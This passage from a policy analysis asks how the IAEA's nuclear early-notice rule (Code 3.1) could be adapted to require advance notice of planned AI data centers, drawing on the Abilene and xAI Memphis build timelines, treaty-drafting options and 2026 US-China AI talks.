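Syria's case supports this reply as far as the law is concerned. Its government couldn't argue that notice wasn't due yet, so it had to claim that the building wasn't a reactor at all. Inspectors could check that claim against physical evidence, such as where a pipe led. But Syria destroyed evidence and kept inspectors away, and this worked for about 17 years. Being in breach had few consequences that Assad's government wasn't already willing to accept.

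The rule might have done more if the governments that knew about the reactor had told the IAEA before the bombing. The agency could then have demanded access to a standing building, and Syria would have found a refusal hard to explain. Israel may have feared that telling the agency would give Syria time to finish the reactor or protect it. The IAEA heard only after the bombing, when there was little left to inspect, so we can't judge from this case how well the rule works when inspectors get a tip in time.

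It is also hard to know whether the rule deters anyone, because a government that considered a secret plant and decided against it would leave little trace, while failures become public. Syria kept building under the rule, which shows only that the rule doesn't deter everyone.

The 2011 finding became useful once Syria had a government that wanted to improve its standing abroad. The new authorities had a formal finding to clear and a specific list of problems to fix, including the missing design information. They supplied that information for the reactor about 25 years after construction began.

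## How much of the nuclear rule carries over to planned AI data centers?

A notice rule for AI data centers could require most of the same information as the nuclear rule, but not with the same 180-day deadlines. Those deadlines suit plants that take years to build, and one company says it set up a large AI cluster in about four months. Private firms also make most of the decisions to build data centers, and they can move or replace the chips after giving notice.

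### What researchers have proposed

An AI data center houses the specialised chips that companies use to train AI models and run them for customers. Researchers studying how states could verify an AI agreement usually start with declarations, in which each state lists its data centers so that inspectors know where to go. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, looked to the nuclear case because inspectors there faced similar problems. They had to cover both governments and companies, protect secrets, and track dual-use items across whole countries. Baker expects that states may have to disclose where their data centers are, and thinks they could accept this because nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

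Baker also points out that the older nuclear system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Later proposals therefore treat hidden data centers as a separate problem. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) counts building an unauthorized data center as a violation in its own right and lists ten ways to detect violations, including satellite images, energy monitoring, customs records and inspections.

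In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) adapted a framework that the IAEA uses. Inspectors would have to check what a state declares, establish that known data centers aren't doing undeclared work, and establish that nobody has a hidden one. An undeclared room inside a declared building falls between the last two tasks. To look for such rooms, Baker and colleagues borrow the IAEA's design verification, in which inspectors compare a building with its plans.

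The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require states to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared facility. Each state would submit a register of its clusters within 120 days of the agreement taking effect and update it at least every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, and an international body would have to approve the transfer.

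The article that contains these duties doesn't require notice of a planned building, so a company could put up a whole data center before anyone had to declare it. The international body would learn of the data center shortly before its first chips arrived, because a large delivery could only go to a declared facility. The original Code 3.1 worked the same way, but with 180 days' notice instead of 14.

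Other proposals have the same gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and sorts their policies into 34 categories, such as chip registers, factory inspections and whistleblower protection. None of the categories is advance notice of a planned data center. A proposal could include such notice under a broader heading, but the idea has had little attention.

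It isn't clear that any law in force in December 2026 requires a company to give advance notice of an AI data center as such. The closest precedent was a US requirement under Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that it made US companies notify their government about large data centers, and he hoped that an international agency could one day monitor national rules of this kind. The agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared in July 2026 were all still proposals.

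### What each step would ask for

Each of the four steps that the IAEA Board approved in 1992 has a fairly natural counterpart:

| When notice is due | What the developer of a data center would report |
|---|---|
| On the decision to build, authorize or modify | Site, purpose, power capacity, planned type and number of chips |
| During design and construction | Changes to these details as the design develops |
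| 180 days before construction | Building plans, power supply, cooling, the network between the chips, entrances for equipment |
| 180 days before the first AI chips arrive | The same details for the building as built |

The first notice would fit on a page. For example, the developer of the data center campus in Abilene, Texas, used by the AI company OpenAI, could have given the address, the purpose, a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, and a plan to install about 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in each of eight buildings.

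Power capacity is the easier of the two measures to state early, because the developer has to arrange the electricity long before it installs chips. But it becomes a poorer guide each year to how much computing a site can do. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a nonprofit research institute's report on seven sites that serve OpenAI, puts Abilene at 1.0 million H100-equivalents for 1.2 gigawatts. It projects 4.2 million for 2 gigawatts at a site in neighbouring Shackelford County, due for completion at the end of 2028. The second site would have about two and a half times as much computing per gigawatt, because newer chips use energy more efficiently. The first notice would therefore also need an estimate of the chips, which the developer would have to correct later. Germany objected in 1992 that it is hard to know at the earliest stage what information is relevant. That objection applies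 more to the chips than to the site or the power supply.

The purpose of a data center is harder to state than that of a nuclear plant, because a company can train a model there one month and run finished models the next. The full questionnaire would help because it would describe the network. According to Scher and colleagues, training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors could study the network plan to see what the data center could do besides its stated purpose, much as they study the piping of a centrifuge cascade.

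The questionnaire would also tell inspectors where to put their equipment. Accounting for chips would be simpler than accounting for gas in a cascade, because inspectors can count chips, like the fuel assemblies in a reactor, and many chips carry serial numbers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a proposal for jointly monitored entrances, so that nobody can take chips out unnoticed, and for cameras that would show anyone removing, adding or modifying them. It rates monitoring entrances as feasible in less than two years. Inspectors would need the building plans to know that they had covered every entrance.

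Inspectors have less need to see these plans before construction at a data center than at a reactor. Baker and colleagues propose devices that intercept the data passing between chips and sensors that measure power use. They think operators could retrofit both to existing hardware. Adding a sensor to a server rack is much easier than cutting a cable route through a reactor's containment wall. But the strongest versions of the network devices would need redesigned hardware next to the chips, so an inspectorate that relied on them would want notice before a company ordered its servers.

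For the last step, the arrival of the first chips is a better substitute for the arrival of nuclear material than the start of operation would be. Deliveries leave shipping records, while companies define "operational" differently, as Epoch AI found when it tried to date the opening of large sites. At Abilene, the first racks of chips arrived in June 2025. OpenAI was running early workloads on them by July, according to its *Stargate advances with partnership with Oracle*, but the first building wasn't fully operational until late September.

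### How fast companies build

Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing at Abilene to 31 May 2024 and the full operation of the first building to about 26 September 2025, 483 days later. Crusoe, which built the campus, likewise says construction began in June 2024 (Crusoe, 2025).

If the 180-day rule applied to chips instead of nuclear material, the first notice would have been due in December 2024, or on 1 January 2025 at the latest. Workers had been on the site for at least six months by then. Under the early rule, a questionnaire based on the construction plans would have been due on 3 December 2023, and the first notice even earlier, on the day of the decision.

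The last step would have worked badly, because Crusoe finished the building and took delivery of chips at the same time. In late June 2025, Epoch AI judged from satellite images that the first building was close to finished, and interior work was due to continue until September. A questionnaire filed in December 2024 could not have described the building as built.

The Memphis cluster of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the harder test. xAI says it finished the project in four months after being told it would take 24. *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the investment firm BOND, gives the time as 122 days and the site as a former Electrolux factory with 750,000 square feet of floor space. The build time comes from xAI, and it isn't clear how much planning and ordering the company did before the first day.

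| Project | Start of work to first use | When a notice due 180 days before first use would fall |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plant in the worked timeline for the 1992 rule | 1,461 days | 1,281 days after work began |
| Abilene, first building | 483 days | 303 days after work began |
| xAI's Memphis cluster | 122 days | 58 days before work began |

GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the gigawatt-scale sites Epoch AI tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation. For the slowest sites, the 180-day rule would bring the first notice about three years into construction, nearly as late as for a nuclear plant.

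At Memphis, the old rule would have required notice before work began, an apparent improvement on its record with nuclear plants. But xAI could have complied without delaying the project only if it had decided on the site at least 58 days before starting work. Any delay would have been longer in practice, because chips have to arrive some time before a cluster can run.

The early rule would have been stricter still, with a questionnaire due 180 days before construction. Added to the 122 days that xAI says it needed, this would have made the shortest possible time from filing to first use 302 days. The waiting period hardly matters for a nuclear plant, but for a company racing its competitors it would be the most burdensome part of the rule, and the company would lobby against it or look for a way around it.

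A much shorter deadline would avoid this drawback, but at a site like Abilene the notice would come even later than under the 180-day rule. So any fixed number of days will be too long for some projects or too short for others. The duty to give notice on the day of the decision avoids this problem because notice is due before work starts, however fast the builder is. At Memphis, it might have given an inspectorate only a little over four months before the cluster was running. That is long enough to visit the building and learn what is going into it, but probably not to influence the design.

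### Converted buildings

xAI built its Memphis cluster quickly partly because the building already existed. In estimating when a new data center will open, Epoch AI assumes by default that 150 days pass between completion of the roof and first operation, while workers fit out the interior and install racks and networks. xAI's 122 days are therefore not so far from the normal time for this last stage.

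By moving into an empty factory, xAI skipped land clearing and the other stages that satellites detect best. Epoch AI uses visible land clearing or local permits to date the start of construction. New cooling equipment and power lines would be visible from above, but probably not until the project was well advanced.

A rule that counts back from the start of construction also has to define construction for existing buildings. If it means clearing land or pouring foundations, a conversion would never trigger the third step, and a company could argue that it hadn't decided to "build" anything. The 1992 text covers decisions to modify an existing facility, but a factory that never held AI chips would not already be listed as one. The nuclear rule had this problem with Iran's tunnels at Fordow, where digging could have begun years before anyone decided to install centrifuges. For data centers,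 the decision that matters is the decision to put AI chips into a building, whatever its original purpose.

Lordstown, Ohio, could become a similar case. One of OpenAI's seven sites is at a plant there where SoftBank and Foxconn make AI servers and other data center equipment. Epoch AI expects a data center of at most 0.3 gigawatts, probably drawing on the factory's existing substation. In February 2026, satellite images showed some cleared land but no large-scale data center construction. Trucks delivering servers to the data center would look much like trucks collecting servers from the factory.

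### Whose decision counts

Under the nuclear rule, a state must give notice when it decides to build a plant or authorizes someone else to build one. In the disputes with Iraq, Iran and Syria, the government was the builder. Most large AI data centers would fall under the second case, because companies decide to build them and governments at most give permission.

Several companies shared the decision at Abilene. Crusoe was building on a campus named after another firm, Lancium. Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene, Texas data center campus* reports that Oracle originally planned to lease the site and sublet it to Microsoft for OpenAI's use. That arrangement changed in January 2025, when OpenAI and Oracle announced the Stargate project. OpenAI later planned to expand the campus from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts but dropped the plan, and Microsoft took the adjacent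 900 megawatts. A notice filed in 2024 would therefore have given the correct location but been wrong about who would use it. Crusoe's role stayed the same, so a duty to give notice would have been easiest to attach to the builder's decision.

Even the builder's decision is hard to date. Norton Rose Fulbright (2024), a law firm that represented Crusoe, announced the deal that October, more than four months after land clearing began. It described two 100-megawatt buildings as the first phase of a 1.2-gigawatt project. On 18 March 2025, Crusoe announced the start of work on the other six buildings. If Crusoe decided on the whole campus in 2024, it would have owed notice of 1.2 gigawatts that year. If it decided in two steps, the first notice would have covered about a sixth of the capacity, and the rest would have followed months later as a modification. A company that wanted to attract less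 attention could claim it had planned in steps.

But companies would find it harder than governments to invent a date. A multibillion-dollar project leaves dated contracts with lawyers, landlords, equipment suppliers and customers. The best evidence of Iran's plans for Fordow came from an archive that Israel seized, whereas a court could order a private company's business partners to produce their records.

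It would be easier to say when a data center was authorized if data centers needed something like a nuclear licence. Developers do apply for building, water and air-quality permits, and at least three of OpenAI's seven sites will burn natural gas on site. But the authorities that issue permits differ from place to place, and a permit for gas turbines needn't mention AI chips. A government that promised other states early notice would first have to require its own companies and local authorities to report planned data centers to it. Without such a law, a company could put its government in breach of an agreement before the government had heard of the project.

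Data centers that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence agencies would pose the same problem as nuclear facilities, since the only record of the decision to build might be secret. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites but still require states to declare those sites.

The politics would also differ from 1992, when nuclear-armed states endorsed a rule that didn't bind them. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China lead the agreement and would have to declare their own data centers. This would remove the complaint that powerful states are exempt, but it would also give both governments more reason to keep the reporting requirements light.

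### Chips that move

An operator can ship a rack of AI chips to another building, which it can't easily do with a reactor. The chips also typically have a working life of only a few years, according to Scher and colleagues, so a data center may go through several generations of them. A refit could greatly increase a site's computing power without a new building or any more electricity. An AI version of the rule would have to treat a large refit as a modification and require notice of the decision to carry it out.

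Companies can also spread chips across many sites. Baker and colleagues count chips in different locations as one cluster if a single entity controls them, because together they can do the work of one large data center. If the duty to report applied to buildings, a company could avoid it by putting a few hundred chips in each of twenty ordinary buildings.

It may therefore be better to track the chips themselves, which are harder to make in secret than nuclear equipment. Belfield notes that each dual-use nuclear item on the main export control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would need to search for hidden data centers only once, when the agreement began. In that case, notice of planned data centers would add much less than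 it does for nuclear facilities, since a state can mine its own uranium.

That is a good argument against relying on notice alone, but it depends on tracking that doesn't exist yet. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which it could trace to the companies that owned them. The other 4.5 million include chips in China and chips whose owners nobody has identified. China is also developing its own chip supply chain, which foreign inspectors could track only with China's consent. A government could require notice of new buildings now, without waiting for an agreement on tracking chips.

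### Sites that anyone can see

The largest data centers are easy to find. Low-resolution satellite images of them are available roughly every three days, and companies announce many of the projects. Epoch AI has published locations and planned capacities for all seven of OpenAI's sites, and expected completion dates for six of them, in most cases more than two years ahead. A formal notice of sites like these would add little to what news readers already know, as with the reactors that Iran announced publicly.

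A notice would add some details that images can't supply. Epoch AI estimates a site's power use partly from its cooling equipment, but the true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice its model's estimate, depending on fan speeds. A notice would also name the owner and the user and commit them to a stated purpose, which inspectors could later compare with what they found.

Smaller sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centers down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues think sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are uncertain about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Wasil and colleagues describe how a state could hide larger sites by building underground, placing a data center inside a power plant, or pumping its heat into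 a large body of water. Epoch AI's public search, which looked only for large facilities, located sites that hold about 15 percent of the world's frontier chips.

A notice rule would therefore be most informative about sites of a few megawatts, which are large enough to matter but could otherwise be overlooked. It couldn't sensibly extend down to the 16-chip limit in the MIRI draft, because three ordinary eight-chip servers exceed that limit and nobody plans a building for so few. A register of chips could cover clusters of that size, but advance notice makes more sense at the scale Baker and colleagues use, thousands of high-end chips.

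A government that wanted a secret data center wouldn't report it, just as Syria didn't report its reactor. But with a duty to report, finding the site would be enough to establish a breach, without evidence of what the chips had been doing. This might be more useful for AI than for nuclear facilities, because inspectors can sample for uranium at an undeclared enrichment plant, while a trained model can be sent elsewhere over a network before they arrive.

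Some governments will see a list of declared sites as a list of targets, as Iran did. The MIRI draft gives them grounds for this, since Scher and colleagues write that concentrating chips in declared facilities makes them easier to watch and, if a state persists in breaking the agreement, easier to disable. Baker's reply to this concern, that states accepted similar risks with their nuclear sites, has been weaker since the bombing of Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan than it was in 2023. The address of a site that anyone can find in satellite images gives an attacker nothing new, but the full questionnaire would, because it would show where the power and cooling enter the building.

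## How could an AI notice rule avoid the legal dispute over Code 3.1?

An agreement on AI data centers could avoid most of the legal dispute over Code 3.1 if it put the notice deadline in the treaty itself, set a procedure for changing the deadline, and stated whether a party may suspend it. A government determined to hide a site would still hide it, but would have fewer legal arguments for doing so.

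### Where to put the deadline

Iran's deadline was in its subsidiary arrangements, so lawyers could argue over whether the arrangements were binding and whether parliament had to approve a change. The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves less room for such arguments because its reporting deadlines are in annexes, which Article XVII makes an integral part of the convention. A parliament that ratifies the convention therefore approves the deadlines too.

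Article XV also sets a procedure for changing the annexes. Any member can propose an administrative or technical change, and the 41-state Executive Council recommends for or against it within 90 days. If the Council is in favour and no member objects within another 90 days, the change passes and normally takes effect for every member 180 days later. If a member objects, the full membership decides, by a two-thirds vote if it can't reach consensus. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, members agreed to add that group of chemicals to the most restricted list. The change took effect in June 2020.

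The IAEA used a similar method in the 1997 Additional Protocol. The Board can amend the protocol's lists of activities and equipment that states must report, and an amendment takes effect four months later. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, Italy, speaking for the European Union, had wanted any addition to the equipment list to require a formal amendment of the protocol.

An AI agreement could copy this procedure, but it would have to say which changes count as technical. Moving a deadline from the arrival of equipment to the decision to build can force a state to disclose a facility years earlier. Under the chemical convention, a member could argue that such a change is more than technical and needs a formal amendment, which a single vote against would defeat. The AI agreement should therefore list notice deadlines among the things the annex procedure can change.

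Governments would then be accepting rules they hadn't seen yet. The United States and China would probably each insist on a veto, which would make changes about as hard as they were under Iran's arrangements. But neither could go back to an older text on its own.

### The case for side texts

The best argument against a binding annex is the 1992 reform. The 180-day deadline was in a side text, so the Board could approve the early-notice rule within about three months. The Additional Protocol, by contrast, needed new legal authority. After years of preparation, a committee negotiated the text from July 1996 to April 1997, and each state then had to accept it separately. If the 180-day deadline had been in the safeguards agreements, the early-notice rule would probably have gone through the same process.

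The flexible text was quicker to approve but did not clearly spread faster. By March 2009, seventeen years after the Board's decision, fewer than 100 non-nuclear-weapon states could have been under the early-notice rule. By then, 85 such states had adopted the Additional Protocol, which was only twelve years old. Both required each state's consent. The early-notice rule did better among the states that mattered most, since Iran was the only state with a large nuclear programme that was not applying it.

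Flexibility would be more valuable for AI than it was for nuclear plants, because nobody yet knows the right deadline or the right measure of capacity. A treaty could keep some of it by dividing up the rules:

- The treaty would contain the duty to give notice and the event that triggers it.
- An annex would set the size threshold, the later deadlines and the contents of the questionnaire.
- A side text for each site would settle details such as the position of cameras, and the two sides could change it by consent.

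The treaty should also state that side texts are binding and that an existing text stays in force until both sides sign a new one. The IAEA could easily have included this provision in its model agreement, and it would have answered the main legal question about Iran's 2007 letter.

### Suspension and withdrawal

Iran suspended a duty under an agreement that had no suspension clause. The United States and Russia later had much the same dispute over New START, their 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

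New START required the United States and Russia to give their missiles and bombers unique identifiers and generally to report changes to a shared database within five days. They exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. In February 2023 Russia announced it was suspending the treaty, which contained a withdrawal clause but no right to suspend. The US State Department called the suspension legally invalid. That June the United States stopped sending Russia updates on the status and location of US missiles and launchers, and called this a lawful countermeasure. The treaty expired in February 2026 with the dispute unresolved.

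| Agreement | How the notice rules can change | Suspension by one party | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's safeguards agreement | Iran and the IAEA agree | No clause | By leaving the NPT, on three months' notice |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Annex procedure for technical changes | No clause | 90 days' notice |
| New START | A joint commission for changes that don't affect substantive rights | No clause | Three months' notice |

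An AI agreement may do better to allow a narrow form of suspension than to ban it, because a state that feared an attack would probably suspend anyway. A party could withhold building plans for up to 90 days if it gave written reasons, and could extend this only with the governing body's consent. It could never withhold the first notice. When the period ended, it would have to supply everything it had withheld. The weakness of this clause is that AI sites can be built quickly. xAI says it set up its Memphis cluster in 122 days, so a state could withhold the plans of a similar site for most of the project.

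The usual withdrawal period has the same problem. A government could announce its withdrawal on the day it started a project as fast as xAI's, and inspectors would lose their rights about a month before the cluster was running. A year's notice would prevent this. The treaty could also require a departing state to report every project it had decided on before its withdrawal took effect. But governments may be less willing to join an agreement that takes longer to leave, especially while AI is changing so quickly.

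Belfield proposes to discourage withdrawal through a chip agreement under which only states that meet an international agency's standards could import the most advanced AI chips. A state that withdrew would presumably lose its supply, but this would put little pressure on a state that can make its own chips. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still get under licence, because China was trying to build its own supply (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

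### A decision that leaves a date

The IAEA and Iran never agreed on when Iran decided to build Fordow. For data centers, the treaty could define the decision date as the earliest of several dated documents: a budget approval, a land purchase or lease, an application for a power connection, a building permit application or an order for AI chips. A developer then couldn't pick whichever date suited it. It also couldn't easily present a large project as a series of small ones, because it would be hard to justify applying for 1.2 gigawatts of power for two small buildings.

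Tying notice to an earlier document will produce more false alarms. A developer may apply for power in several places and build in only one. Each application would trigger a notice, and a rival government that added them up would overestimate how much would be built and might speed up its own construction. The treaty could require developers to promptly cancel notices for abandoned projects, though companies have little reason to admit that a project has failed.

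Government projects need another clause, since the documents may be secret. The treaty could presume that a state decided on a project at least 180 days before workers first cleared land or fitted out a building, unless the state produced documents showing a later date. Under that presumption, a state that had given no notice by the time work began would be in breach. It would have to open secret files to prove its innocence. An arbitrator could read them in private, but some governments would rather accept a finding of breach.

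A state also has to learn about private projects before it can report them. The Slovenian newspaper Delo reports in *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* that no US federal law requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents, so the government may have little to pass on. The Chinese government has much more power over companies, but several agencies share the oversight.

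In 1996, when the IAEA wanted information on nuclear work that states didn't control, Australia and Japan proposed that states promise only to make all reasonable efforts to report it. In an AI agreement, that wording would excuse most late notices, because private companies build most of the data centers. The treaty should instead make the state responsible for reporting and require it to pass a domestic reporting law before the treaty takes effect there. This would delay the agreement, and in the United States, Congress would have to pass the law.

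### Visits during construction

When Iran refused visits to the unfinished Arak reactor, its safeguards agreement didn't say explicitly that the IAEA's right to visit was the same at every stage of construction. The Secretariat's 1992 paper, however, stated that the IAEA would examine new facilities during "construction, commissioning, operation and subsequent phases". An AI treaty should include that sentence in its main text and add that a dispute over the deadline doesn't suspend the visits.

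The chemical convention goes further for the most dangerous substances, such as nerve agents that states may make in small amounts for research or protection. A state must describe a new facility at least 180 days before it starts operating and conclude an inspection agreement with the convention's organisation before using it. The 180-day deadline has the same weakness as the original Code 3.1. But a state that delays the inspection agreement also delays the opening of its own plant, whereas Iran could keep building at Arak while it refused visits.

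A similar rule for data centers would bar an operator from switching on its chips until inspectors had visited. Waiting could be expensive for a company racing its competitors, so the treaty would need a time limit. If inspectors hadn't come within, say, two weeks of a request, the operator could go ahead. An understaffed inspectorate that missed the deadline would lose its best chance to see the site.

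Governments will also suspect, as Iran had some reason to at Arak, that inspectors are gathering information for someone else. A clause could let inspectors use what they learn only to check the notice. But they would then have to ignore any evidence they happened to see of a more serious breach, and the other parties would be unlikely to accept that.

### Projects already under way

If Iran decided to build Fordow before it accepted the early notice rule in 2003, it is unclear whether Iran ever had to give a first notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids most of this uncertainty. A state must declare an existing nerve agent facility within 30 days of the convention taking effect for that state, and any facility that hasn't started operating falls under the deadline for new ones.

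An AI agreement could require each state to report, within 30 days of joining, every large data center that it had decided to build but not finished. It could also hold each project to the reporting duties that applied on the day of that decision, so that a later change to the deadline could add duties but not remove them. Under that clause, Iran's letter of March 2007, even if valid, couldn't have excused Iran from reporting a plant that it had decided to build in 2006.

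The first filing would be large, and some of the information would arrive too late to influence designs. Companies may also have promised secrecy to landlords, suppliers or customers. Bulgaria raised a similar concern in 1992 about foreign designers of nuclear plants. A domestic reporting law could override such contracts at home, but a foreign supplier could still object in its own courts.

If the treaty exempted projects already under way, companies would rush to start before it took effect. Applying the rule to all unfinished projects removes that incentive, though some developers will complain that the rules changed after they had committed their money.

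### What a late notice counts as

The IAEA never settled whether late notice breaks the safeguards agreement itself or only the subsidiary arrangements. An AI treaty could define breaches in advance. It could treat late notice that a state corrects within 30 days as a minor breach, and installing chips at an unreported site or refusing a visit as a serious one. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate with verification a procedural violation. The other parties then wouldn't need to prove what the state was hiding.

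Who decides disputes under the rule matters as much as the definition. Wasil and colleagues leave this question, and how an institution should handle violations, to later research. Technical staff could establish the dates, arbitrators could settle disputes about the text, and a political body could choose the response. Arbitration should start automatically after a fixed period, since neither Iran nor the IAEA seems ever to have requested it.

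The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members respond to a violation by restricting a state's rights. In April 2021 they suspended Syria's right to vote after investigators concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons. Belfield would let governments penalise the companies according to how much they were to blame. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that no state could use verification against a rival.

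Fixed penalties could also make a political body less willing to find a breach, since it would have to act on the finding. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 and took 15 months to report it to the Security Council. If a report had followed automatically, the Board might have waited longer to make the finding. In an agreement led by the United States and China, each could block action against itself, so arbitrators could reliably provide at most a public ruling, which no one has obtained on Code 3.1.

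### Locations and trade secrets

A notice of a planned data center can help competitors and attackers because it reveals how much capacity a company wants, where, and roughly when. The treaty could limit the first notice to one page and share it with the inspectorate and governments but not the public. Detailed building plans would stay in the country for inspectors to read there. Iran had a similar option and still didn't let the IAEA read the Isfahan questionnaire in Tehran. A confidentiality clause can therefore remove a reason for refusing, but a country might still withhold the documents.

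An AI treaty also needs a remedy for leaks, since Iran gave leaks as one reason for dropping the early notice rule in 2007. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality and a commission that settles disputes over breaches. An AI treaty could copy these and also let a state with a credible complaint withhold the kind of documents that leaked until the commission rules, though the state would still have to give the first notice. A government could invent a leak to gain time, so the commission would have to rule within weeks.

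Technology can protect some secrets once a data center is running. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to check which models, data and code an operator used without being able to copy them, but much of the equipment for this doesn't exist yet. The equipment also wouldn't hide the data center's location from an attacker.

In 1988, India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. Nobody verifies the lists, but the exchange has continued despite the hostility between the two countries. An AI agreement could include a similar pledge not to attack declared data centers. This would be hard to combine with the MIRI draft, which counts it as an advantage that declared sites are easier to disable. Drafters would have to decide whether protecting declared sites or being able to disable them matters more.

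### What the United States and China have agreed

The 2026 talks between the United States and China have not produced a duty to give notice of planned data centers. In September the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, and neither quoted passage mentions construction. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said in November that the channel would let each side warn the other promptly about serious incidents, and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

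After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that month, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details of their content or timing (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. None of the written statements from the talks include that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

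If the two governments relied on an oral understanding about notice of data centers, they would repeat the problem with Code 3.1 in a worse form. Iran and the IAEA disagreed over which of two written versions of the rule applied. With no written text, each government could later give its own account of what it had promised.

The incident channel could still help with a notice rule. The United States and the Soviet Union set up centers in 1987 to exchange messages to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and the United States and Russia later used them to send New START notifications. Two governments that already have a working channel would only need to agree on a new kind of message. Such an agreement may be a long way off, since Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

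Trump has also said that he won't allow American companies to build data centers abroad. To enforce that, his government would have to find out what companies plan to build, and where, before they build it. It would then have much of the information needed for a first notice, at least for American projects overseas.
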